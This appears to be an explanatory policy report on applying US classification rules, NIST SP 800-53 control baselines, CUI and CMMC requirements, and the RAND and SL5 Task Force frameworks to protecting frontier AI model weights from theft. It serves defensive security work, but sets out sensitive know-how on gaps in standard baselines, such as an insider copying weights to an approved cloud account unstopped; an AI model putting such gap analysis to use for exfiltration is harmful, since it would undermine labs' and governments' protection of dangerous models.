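# Using classified-information and defense security standards to protect AI model weights

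## What model weights are and which government rules could cover them

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers set during its training. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, can have a trillion of them. The weights and a fairly short program that specifies how to combine them make up the model, so anyone with a copy of both and enough hardware can run it. The most capable models, known as frontier models, come from a handful of companies, called "labs", which mostly do not release the weights of their best models.

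The United States has spent decades developing ways to keep secrets from foreign intelligence services, including catalogs of security controls, approval procedures for cloud services, shielded rooms, background investigations, two-person rules and a separate secrecy law for nuclear weapons. Officials designed nearly all of these for government information, which a private lab's weights are not. Anyone who wants to use them to protect weights needs to know what each one is for and how it could legally apply.

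### Weights and checkpoints as things to steal

The size of a weight file in bytes is the number of weights (or parameters) in the model times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by 8. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte (TB) at 8 bits per parameter and 2 TB at 16 bits.

Training produces files larger than the finished model. A run lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which fail, so the lab regularly saves the model's state in a checkpoint and resumes from the latest one. A common recipe stores each weight at 32 bits along with two 32-bit running averages used to compute the next update. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or roughly 12 TB for a trillion-parameter model. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the averages, round the weights to 8 bits and take only 1 TB. A late checkpoint may be more useful to the thief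 than the finished model if it was saved before the lab trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Copies of a model's weights also exist outside the training cluster. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that studied how to secure weights, lists five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, the lab's own internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations where another organization runs the model on its own machines. In the public service alone, every group of chips that answers queries independently needs the full set of weights in memory, and a popular model runs on many such groups. RAND says thieves can get in through stray, less secure copies, and that many other defenses depend on first gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems.

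One copy is enough because the weights contain the results of all the expensive work that goes into a model. A thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The lab cannot monitor how the thief uses the model, cut off access by closing an account, or recall the file. RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

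The size of model weights does little to protect them unless outgoing traffic is limited. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that copying terabytes is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Moving 1 TB takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore protect weights far better than they protect a short document such as a two-page war plan. Weights also differ from ordinary secrets in a way that helps the lab, because nobody can memorize a terabyte. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture and can memorize it, but RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require the ability to read out the full weights.

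RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) grade a system by the attackers it should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals who make opportunistic attempts. An SL3 system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. SL4 is aimed at the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 is a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The roughly thirty experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.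 Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, considers SL5 necessary only where keeping out such operations is critical, according to a correction AI Frontiers made to its own account of Nevo's view.

### The ladder of government information

The least restricted government information is open to the public. The next level up is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Examples include tax records and export-controlled technical data. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, runs the CUI program and issued new guidance for it on 2 September (ISOO 2026).

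Above CUI come the three classified levels. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines each by the harm that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure:

- Confidential: damage to the national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

The official must be able to identify or describe the damage at every level. If there is significant doubt about which level applies, the information gets the lower one, and if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be secret at all, it stays unclassified. To see a classified item, a person needs a favorable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that item.

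Two other categories exist alongside the classification levels. Compartmented information is classified information, often about intelligence sources and methods. Only people admitted to a named compartment may see it, whatever their clearance. The executive order allows similar restrictions, called special access programs, when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal rules for its level would not protect it. Restricted Data is nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret, whoever produces it, and the executive order leaves it to that Act.

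Around these categories the government has built a second set of rules about computers, clouds, buildings and companies. The table covers both.

| Regime | Who issues it | What it protects | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI program (Executive Order 13556) | The President; ISOO runs it | Sensitive but unclassified government information | Agencies; contractors through their contracts |
| Classification (Executive Order 13526) | The President; ISOO writes the directives | Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information | Agencies, and the contractors, licensees and grantees that handle it |
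| Special access programs | Four cabinet secretaries, the Attorney General or the Director of National Intelligence | Classified information under exceptional threat | The people and companies admitted to each program |
| Restricted Data (Atomic Energy Act of 1954) | Congress; the Department of Energy administers it | Nuclear weapons information and related material | Everyone, private persons included |
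| Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalog of controls | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Federal information systems | Agencies and those who run systems for them |
| SP 800-171 and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | NIST; the Defense Department | CUI on contractors' own systems | Defense contractors, through their contracts |
| FedRAMP and the Defense Department's impact levels | General Services Administration; Defense Information Systems Agency | Government data in commercial clouds | Cloud providers that sell to agencies |
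| Standards for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) | Director of National Intelligence | Rooms and buildings for compartmented information | Agencies and contractors that operate them |
| Industrial security rules | The Defense Department | Classified information in company hands | Companies with a facility clearance |

### Why a private lab's weights fall outside

Executive Order 13526 is still in force. In ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the office's director cited it as the source of the classification rules. Under the order, an official may classify information only if these four conditions hold: the official has classification authority; the government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it; the information falls into one of eight subject categories; and its disclosure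 threatens damage that the official can describe.

A frontier model would easily meet three of these conditions. The subject categories include scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. An official who has seen what a model can do in a cyberattack could probably describe the damage that would follow if a rival state obtained it. The remaining condition is the obstacle, because a lab trained the model with private money, on private or rented machines, for its own customers. The order's definitions leave no easy way around this, since they limit "information" to material that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. That limit applies however dangerous a theft would be.

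If an agency pays a lab to adapt a model using classified documents, the adapted weights would very probably be classified, while the commercial model the lab started from would not. The lab produced the adapted weights for the government, and they may well reproduce the documents in a new form, which is close to how the order defines derivative classification. A copy that a lab lends to an agency for testing is harder to place, because the order's definitions do not include "control". Contractors, licensees and grantees who originate information they believe requires classification must protect it and send it to the competent agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This duty covers only information as the order defines it, so a government contract for one product does not make a lab's other files classified.

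CUI has much the same limit, because it covers only information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf. ISOO has written about AI under both orders. Its Notice 2026-01 of 30 March (ISOO, 2026) forbids agency staff to enter classified information or CUI into AI systems that connect to the internet or to other environments without the proper approval. The notice is concerned with government secrets leaking through a model and has no rule for keeping the weights themselves secret. Restricted Data is the exception in the table, since the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information even when it is privately owned. But a general-purpose model does not count as nuclear information merely because it is dangerous.

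### Contract, imitation and new law

ISOO Notice 2026-02, on apps for remembering the combinations of safes, shows how such rules can apply outside government (ISOO, 2026). Its guidance binds federal agencies, but it binds the public only where a law or regulation provides for that or a contract incorporates it. Similar rules for model weights could therefore bind a lab only through a contract or new law, though a lab could also follow them voluntarily.

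Congress has begun to use contracts to set security rules for AI. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the framework is to cover both physical and cyber security. The department is then to add the framework to its procurement rules and to CMMC, so that it applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

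S. 5601, a bill two senators introduced on 29 September 2026, would go further by requiring the largest AI suppliers to report their measures against the theft of model weights and recertify them at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that has spent that much. The bill mostly concerns reporting and does not itself prescribe a level of security.

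The contract route is weak because it binds only labs that have contracts. According to the same article, the Pentagon made new agreements with eight companies in May 2026 but left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over military uses of its models. Even a lab with a contract may have to protect only the copy it supplies, unless the clause also covers the training cluster and the checkpoints, which hold the same weights.

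Companies that follow the government's rules voluntarily can cover every copy of their weights from the start, and most of the rulebooks are public. RAND's security levels already borrow from them. SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171 or an equivalent, SL4 adds compliance with the FedRAMP High standards for cloud services, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented information. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. Help under these partnerships may include threat intelligence, staff vetting, better security at data centers and technical support similar to what defense contractors receive.

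A lab cannot copy the authority behind the rules. It can build a room to SCIF specifications, but it cannot accredit the room or grant its engineers security clearances. Marking a file "Secret" does not make it a state secret in law. The lab can also drop these measures when they become inconvenient.

New law could remove the ownership limit. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length on the harms of excessive government secrecy, argues for this step. His *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) proposes a classification system that would treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets, with audited data centers and federal clearances for staff. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. A White House task force would decide where to draw the line, so the hardest part of the proposal is still open. A president could amend Executive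 Order 13526 without Congress, but the order directs the executive branch and those who handle its information. Making a company's own property secret against its will would very probably take a statute.

No such statute is close to passing. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security sets up voluntary government access to new models before release and states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported in November. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, however, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. Most of the bills before Congress address something other than theft. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require government review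 of a model's dangerous capabilities before release. The AI Cyber Defense Act does concern protection, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that its standards would be voluntary and that those for protecting models deal with distillation, in which an outsider uses a model's answers to extract its abilities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for rules on frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

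### The vocabulary of controls

The rules use the same terms whichever route applies. A control is a single security requirement with an identifier. For example, AC-3(2) in SP 800-53 requires a system to enforce dual authorization for actions that the organization specifies, and a lab could specify exporting a checkpoint as one of those actions.

The catalog is too long to apply in full, so officials start from a baseline, a preselected set of controls for systems whose compromise would cause a given level of harm. NIST publishes low, moderate and high baselines. The high baseline is for systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects. None of the three includes AC-3(2), so officials who want that control have to add it.

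An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system by adding, removing or tightening controls. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for the government's military and intelligence systems, has published an overlay for systems that hold classified information. An overlay for weight storage could add AC-3(2) and specify which actions require two people.

Authorization is a named official's written decision that the remaining risk is acceptable and the system may operate. An agency official who signs an authorization to operate for a cloud service takes responsibility for that judgment. Accreditation is a formal finding that something meets the standard for a particular use, as when an intelligence agency's accrediting official inspects a finished room and approves it as a SCIF. Older documents also use "accreditation" for computer systems, where "authorization" is now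 the usual term. ISOO's March 2026 notice still uses "accreditation" for the environments in which officials may handle classified information.

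## Choosing and tailoring controls from NIST SP 800-53

The SP 800-53 catalog has 1,014 active controls and enhancements in 20 families, according to FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*. An enhancement strengthens a control and has its own number in parentheses. For example, SC-7 requires an organization to monitor and control traffic at the boundary of its system, and SC-7(10) also requires it to prevent exfiltration, the removal of information without permission.

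Agencies choose controls from the catalog in a fixed order. They rate the harm a breach would do, take the matching baseline, fill in the details that the controls leave open, add or remove controls, and document the result. Federal law and White House budget office policy make a minimum set of controls compulsory for federal systems, but NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) offers the baselines to private firms as well. A lab can follow the same steps, but it makes every judgment itself, and a few of those judgments largely determine whether the controls would stop someone from stealing the weights.

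### Rating the harm

The rating follows Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, which NIST issued in 2004. The organization considers three kinds of loss separately:

- Loss of confidentiality: someone reads the information without permission.
- Loss of integrity: someone improperly alters or destroys it.
- Loss of availability: the people who need it cannot get to it.

Each loss gets a rating of low, moderate or high, depending on whether its effect on the organization's operations, its assets or individuals would be limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic. For the final weights of a frontier model, the result might look like this:

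{(confidentiality, high), (integrity, high), (availability, moderate)}

A companion standard, FIPS 200, sets the whole system's rating to the highest of the three ratings, which security staff call the high-water mark. Here the ratings are high, high and moderate, so the system is rated high and gets the High baseline.

The next table applies the rule to four things a lab has to protect. The ratings are judgments, and a lab could reasonably disagree with some of them.

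| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Mid-training checkpoint | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Encryption keys for the weights | High | High | High | High |
| Evaluation log (test scores only) | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |

The final weights rate high on confidentiality because the lab cannot undo a theft and the thief may use the model to attack infrastructure or endanger lives. They rate high on integrity because someone who can alter them could plant harmful behavior in a product that many customers rely on. They rate only moderate on availability because the lab has other copies, so losing one would interrupt the service without destroying the model.

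A thief with enough hardware can finish training a stolen checkpoint, so its confidentiality rating is also high. If the lab resumes training from a checkpoint that someone has tampered with, the change may carry over into every later version. Losing a single checkpoint does much less harm. If a run takes 90 days, costs $100 million and saves its state every three hours, losing the latest save costs at most about $140,000 of repeated work.

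An encryption key needs a rating at least as high as that of whatever it unlocks. Keys also lack the protection that weights get from their large size. A common type of key is only 32 bytes long, so an insider could write it on a slip of paper, and limits on network traffic would not stop someone from sending it out. A key's availability rating is also high, because a lab that loses its only copy permanently loses everything encrypted with it.

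A list of test scores is of little use to an outsider, but someone who edited it could hide that a model had crossed a danger threshold. A log that also holds the model's full answers to questions about making pathogens is far more sensitive, so its confidentiality and overall ratings would both be high.

These ratings apply to whole systems, so it matters where the lab stores each item. If the evaluation log is on the same system as the weights, it gets the High controls too, and everyone who wants to see the scores needs an account on the lab's most sensitive system. Moving the log elsewhere makes it cheaper to protect and keeps those people off the system that holds the weights. Keys should also be on a separate system, because an intruder who breaks into a machine that holds both the encrypted weights and the key can decrypt the weights.

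Ratings also change over time. A checkpoint from the first hours of training is worth almost nothing to a thief, while one from the last week may be worth nearly as much as the finished model. In its guide to tailoring controls for AI systems, DoD (2025) recommends that system owners review the rating as the system develops, at the latest whenever an official re-authorizes it. But a training run can start and finish between two such reviews, so a lab would do better to rate the training system from the outset for the most capable checkpoint it will hold.

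CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) sets out a parallel procedure for military and intelligence systems. It keeps the three ratings separate instead of applying a high-water mark, which gives 27 possible combinations, and each rating brings in its own controls. According to DoD, its organizations have had to choose controls this way for all their systems since 2023. A lab would have good reason to copy the method, because some of the availability controls in the High baseline work against secrecy.

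### What the High baseline contains

The High baseline has 370 controls and enhancements, 287 of which are also in the Moderate baseline, and the Low baseline has 149, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an online listing of the catalog. NIST last updated the text of SP 800-53B, which defines the baselines, on 10 December 2020 (NIST, 2020). A more recent release of the catalog, in August 2025, dealt with the security of patches and software updates, as Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security* reported. That release is useful to a lab, which installs a lot of third-party software, but it does not address the theft of large files.

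Nine of the families account for 257 of the 370 entries.

| Family | Entries in High | Examples that matter for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 46 | AC-6 limits each account to the access its work requires; AC-2(12) watches for unusual account use |
| Contingency planning | 35 | CP-9 requires backups; CP-6 requires a second storage site |
| Configuration management | 32 | CM-7(5) lets only approved software run; CM-12 records where information is and who can reach it |
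| System and communications protection | 30 | SC-7(5) blocks all network traffic that nobody has approved; SC-28(1) encrypts stored files |
| System and information integrity | 28 | SI-4(4) monitors incoming and outgoing traffic; SI-7(15) authenticates software before installation |
| Identification and authentication | 26 | IA-2(1) requires administrators to log in with more than a password |
| Audit and accountability | 25 | AU-12 generates logs; AU-9(2) keeps them on a separate system |
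| Physical and environmental protection | 25 | PE-3(1) controls access to the machines as well as to the building |
| Personnel security | 10 | PS-3 requires screening before anyone gets access |

Weights would be much harder to steal from a lab that met all of these requirements than from one with ordinary corporate security. The lab would know which systems held copies of the weights, encrypt those copies, block unapproved traffic and keep logs that an intruder could not easily erase. CM-12 is particularly helpful because a lab must know where its copies are to protect them.

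The controls in contingency planning, the second-largest family, are meant to keep systems running, as are 11 controls in the physical family that cover power, lighting, fire, climate and water. Together these controls make up about an eighth of the baseline and do little to stop theft. Some make theft easier, because backups and second storage sites create more copies of the weights to guard. A lab can limit this risk by keeping very few backups, encrypting them as CP-9(8) requires, storing the keys elsewhere and guarding the backup site as strictly as the main one.

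### The controls that matter most for theft

Four entries in the catalog bear directly on whether someone can walk off with the weights. The High baseline includes only one of them.

| Control | What it requires | In the High baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two authorized people must approve the actions that the organization lists | No |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | The organization must prevent exfiltration and regularly test whether it has succeeded | No |
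| SC-7(21), isolation of system components | Boundary protection must isolate the components that the organization lists | Yes |
| SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | Hardware must keep the listed security domains apart and enforce the policy between them | No |

The gaps matter because a lab can meet every requirement of the High baseline and still lose its weights to an insider. Suppose an engineer regularly copies checkpoints to a cloud storage account for testing. AC-6 allows the access because the engineer's job requires it, and SC-7(5) allows the traffic because the lab has approved the account as a destination. If the engineer then copies the final weights to the same account and downloads them from there, the monitoring system may raise an alarm, and the logs will probably show who did it. But the logs can't be used to recover the stolen copy, and nothing in the baseline requires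 the lab to stop the transfer.

AC-3(2) would have required a second person to approve the transfer, provided the lab had listed it as an action that needs two people. The High baseline includes none of the catalog's other two-person rules, such as CP-9(7) for deleting backups. It does include AC-5, separation of duties, which divides sensitive tasks among different people, but one person can still complete a harmful action that falls entirely within their own duties.

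SC-7(10) would have required the lab to test whether such a copy could succeed. Testing is the more valuable half of the control, because a team that tries to smuggle out a dummy file the size of the weights will discover routes the designers overlooked. NIST's commentary suggests looking for unusual volumes of traffic and disconnecting external networks when they aren't needed. A physical cap on outgoing bandwidth would be even stronger.

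The baseline includes SC-7(21), which requires isolating system components, but the control is weaker than it looks because the organization chooses which ones. A lab could comply by putting a firewall around its payroll system and leaving out the servers that hold its model weights. The organization also chooses the method. NIST's commentary accepts routers, firewalls, virtual machines and separate encryption keys as well as physically separate networks, and these differ greatly in how long they would delay a state intelligence service.

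SC-49 requires separation enforced by hardware, which can survive an attacker taking over a machine's operating system. The High baseline includes SC-39, which keeps running programs apart, but this separation is usually enforced by the operating system, so an attacker who controls the operating system can often read any program's memory. NIST describes hardware separation as stronger than software separation and intends it for threats that need the extra strength.

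These omissions are consistent with the purpose of the baselines, which is to protect ordinary federal systems at a tolerable cost. In the catalog's previous revision, published in 2013, NIST listed insiders and advanced persistent threats (well-resourced attackers who stay inside a network for long periods) among the situations its baselines did not address. Those are the two main threats to weights. A contract or law that demanded only "the High baseline" would therefore require a lab to install emergency lighting, but not to have a second person approve the export of its best model. Whoever drafts such a clause should name the missing controls and specify the values for their blanks.

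### Tailoring the baseline

NIST calls adapting a baseline "tailoring", and it begins with filling in the blanks that controls leave for the organization. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, which gives cloud providers values for some blanks, reproduces a typical one in AC-6(1), which requires an organization to authorize access to certain security functions for "individuals and roles" that it names. A lab could name three custodians who may change the rules on outgoing traffic and two other people who may release encryption keys. It could also write "all engineering staff" and still comply on paper. Two labs can therefore truthfully claim the same control but have very different protection, and an outsider can tell the difference only by reading the values each lab chose.

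The organization may then drop controls that do not fit. IA-2(12), which is in all three baselines, requires systems to accept the identity cards that federal employees carry. A private lab whose staff have no such cards can leave it out, while keeping the separate requirement for strong login. Controls on wireless networks need little work in a room where the lab has removed all wireless hardware.

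If a control is relevant but impractical, the organization can use a compensating control, a different measure that gives comparable protection. For example, SI-2 requires an organization to install security updates within a period that it sets. A lab may be unwilling to restart thousands of machines in the middle of a training run, so it could instead cut them off from every network an attacker might use to exploit the unpatched flaw, then install the update at the next planned stop. This works only if the isolation is effective, so the lab should test it before postponing the update.

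Finally, the organization adds controls that the baseline lacks. For the four assets, tailoring might produce the following.

| Asset | Start from | Add | Most important blank | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | High | AC-3(2), SC-7(10), SC-49 | Actions that need two people: exporting the weights, approving a new place to store them | Keep as few backups as recovery allows |
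| Mid-training checkpoint | High | AC-3(2), SC-7(10), SC-49 | Actions that need two people: moving a checkpoint out of the training cluster | Delete old checkpoints on a schedule |
| Encryption keys | High | AC-3(2), SC-28(3) | Type of key storage: dedicated hardware that never reveals the key | Split the backup key among several people |
| Evaluation log | Moderate | AU-10 | Actions that must be traceable to a person: changing or deleting a score | Keep it off the weight systems |

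The checkpoint row shows why the blanks need thought. Software writes a checkpoint every few hours, and no lab will have two people approve each one. If the lab listed "creating a copy of the weights" as an action that needs two people, staff would soon find a way around the rule. Listing only transfers out of the cluster doesn't interrupt the training run and still covers the point where theft becomes possible. For the evaluation log, adding only AU-10 from the High baseline is enough. It requires evidence of who performed an action, which addresses the main risk, that someone quietly rewrites a result.

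The last step is to document the choices. DoD requires system owners to record every departure from the baseline in a security plan, so that the official who authorizes the system can see what risk remains. If a departure leaves an unaddressed risk, the owners must also enter it in a plan of action and milestones and track it until they close it. DoD warns that tailoring does not entitle anyone to accept unmanageable risks or skip steps.

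A lab can easily copy these documents, but it will find it harder to appoint an equivalent official who is not responsible for the model's release date. If the executive who signs the security plan also has to ship the model, the plan may list many exceptions and change nothing. The plan should also state which controls the lab inherits, such as the guards and door locks of a data center it rents. The strength of an inherited control depends on how the provider implements it, and the provider may have rated its building for much less valuable contents.

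### Ready-made adaptations for AI

Few labs will want to tailor hundreds of controls from scratch. Several organizations have begun to do this work for them, but with very different attackers in mind.

NIST's own effort is the most cautious. In January, NIST (2026) outlined a series of overlays for securing AI systems, with separate volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents and AI developers. It planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST assumes that an organization using the overlays has rated its AI system as moderate and already put the Moderate baseline in place. It invited comments on that assumption and said it might revise it.

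The moderate rating suits the examples in the volume on predictive AI, which NIST outlined in the most detail. One is a system that predicts when machinery will fail, and the other screens job applicants. The series takes its threats from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which includes poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. It does not aim to stop a particular class of attacker. The outline does propose adding SC-7(10), an anti-theft control that NIST's High baseline lacks. The volume for developers is the most relevant to frontier labs. If it keeps the moderate assumption, it will start from a rating that is clearly too low for a frontier model's weights.

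RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organized cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a lab could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. RAND's 2024 study had identified 38 attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a web page by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The shorter list presumably leaves out attacks that criminals and lone insiders could rarely carry out.

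The SL3 set is smaller than NIST's Moderate baseline but not necessarily weaker, because RAND chose its controls to counter attacks on weights, while the baseline also has to keep an agency's services running. Its timetable may be its most useful feature, since a lab can finish the work before the models it is protecting are obsolete. The Substack essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that frontier companies are already roughly at SL3, but that this is inadequate now that the models could help with cyberattacks and perhaps soon with biological weapons. Outsiders cannot verify the companies' level without seeing their assessments.

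The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is preparing for the strongest attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out version 0.1 of its draft overlay. It describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The contributors it acknowledges include OpenAI's security chief, Google Cloud's former security chief, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though they do not necessarily endorse all of the draft.

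The overlay has just 43 controls because it covers only what a lab must start years ahead. A lab cannot turn an ordinary data center into a shielded one at short notice, and chip makers must include security features in a design before sending it to the factory. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if the buildings, chips and vetted staff are already in place. A lab that met all 43 controls would still be far from SL5, because most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary, according to Thiergart and colleagues.

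The Task Force plans to take those other controls from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Pentagon's standard for commercial clouds that hold Secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for browsing the selection, describes IL6 as four layers: FedRAMP High, the CNSS rules for national security systems, the overlay for classified information, and the Pentagon's additions to FedRAMP. Where the layers conflict, the later one prevails. Building on IL6 saves the Task Force from restating hundreds of requirements and lets the overlay show only what is different for AI. IL6 is also a much closer match to the problem of protecting weights than the Moderate baseline, because its rules are for secrets that foreign intelligence services seek.

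All four of the theft controls are in the SL5 overlay, and Thiergart and colleagues fill in some of their blanks:

- For SC-7(21), the components to isolate are "Weight Enclaves", cut-off parts of the network that hold the weights and every system that reads them directly.
- For SC-49, the two domains to separate are the AI chip and the computer that hosts it, so that someone who has taken over the host still cannot read the chip's memory.
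- For AC-3(2), the lab chooses the actions but should concentrate on weights and their keys, and one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.
- For SC-7(10), hardware must cap the outgoing bandwidth of each enclave at a rate that makes theft impractically slow.

The draft doesn't specify a figure for the bandwidth cap or an interval for the exfiltration tests. It lists the cap as an open question, which is reasonable because the right number depends on the size of the model. But a lab that adopted the draft today could set the cap too high to be useful.

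Of the 43 controls, 21 are also in NIST's High baseline, so much of the difference lies in how strictly the SL5 overlay applies them. For example, CM-7(5), which allows only approved software to run, is also in the Moderate baseline. The overlay's version bans writing and running code interactively inside a Weight Enclave and requires every program to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. This is a drastic change for researchers who are used to trying an idea within minutes, but the overlay allows freer experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

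| Adaptation | Starts from | Built against | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI overlays | Moderate baseline | Known types of attack on AI systems, with no particular attacker specified | Outline in January 2026; final versions planned for 2027 |
| RAND's SL3 set | SP 800-53, adapted to weights | Organized cybercrime and insiders | Published in August 2026; takes six to 12 months |
| SL5 Task Force overlay | IL6, in the planned full version | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Draft 0.1 in March 2026; aims at readiness by 2028 or 2029 |

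A lab could work on the SL3 set and the SL5 overlay at the same time, putting the SL3 controls in place over the next year while it orders the chips and designs the buildings that SL5 requires. The chips and buildings have long lead times, so a lab that finished SL3 before starting on them would probably miss the Task Force's date.

Protecting models while they are being run, rather than trained, may be possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that would only run trained models, and judges that they can be built today with proven technology. The design relies on strict partitioning, devices that pass data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND recommends such centers for national security and emergency response. The Task Force has a harder problem because it also wants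 to protect training and research, where hundreds of people and programs constantly need to change what the machines are doing.

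## Protecting supporting information under the CUI rules and CMMC

A lab's security plan lists its controls and every exception to them, so it would be very useful to a thief. A data center's floor plans, its network diagrams and a list of the people who can release encryption keys would be useful too. Many of these documents have to leave the lab because architects, electricians, equipment makers and security consultants need them to do their work.

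The Defense Department's contracts require its suppliers to protect CUI to NIST's SP 800-171 standard, and the department created CMMC to check whether they do. A lab can apply the same standard to its supporting documents and to the companies that handle them, but the standard is too weak for the weights themselves.

### What counts as CUI

CUI covers only information that the government holds or that someone handles on its behalf, and only in categories that existing law or policy protects. The National Archives keeps a public registry of these categories, which include technical data with military uses, weaknesses in information systems, and the physical security of important sites.

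Sensitivity alone does not make information CUI. A drawing of a lab's server room is not CUI if the lab commissions it for its own use, but it probably is if the lab prepares it under a Pentagon contract to host a military version of its model. A lab that wants to protect both drawings the same way has to write its own rule. It should also give its private category a different name, because marking company papers "CUI" would confuse staff about which ones carry legal duties.

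### How the duty reaches suppliers

A company's duty to protect CUI comes from clauses in its contract. The main one, DFARS 252.204-7012, is part of the Defense Department's supplement to the federal procurement rules. It requires the contractor to apply SP 800-171 to its own systems that hold the department's CUI, and to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The contractor must include the same clause in every subcontract that involves the information. Subcontractors must do the same, so a machine shop three tiers down can have these duties without ever dealing with the Pentagon.

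Two further clauses add CMMC requirements. According to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*, contracting officers generally include them in every solicitation except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, which are products that a company sells in quantity to the public and supplies to the government unchanged. A lab that sells the Pentagon the same chatbot it sells the public might qualify for the exception. Outside defense, the rules are less uniform. Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) noted that a procurement rule that would set CUI duties for contractors across the government was still a proposal in July.

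### The requirements and the three levels

NIST created SP 800-171 by shortening the Moderate baseline, keeping the controls that protect confidentiality and dropping most of those that keep systems running or that only a federal agency could carry out. CMMC uses Revision 2, which has 110 requirements, although NIST replaced it in 2024 with a revision that has 97. Revision 2 requires organizations to block network traffic by default, escort visitors, and use multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, in addition to a password.

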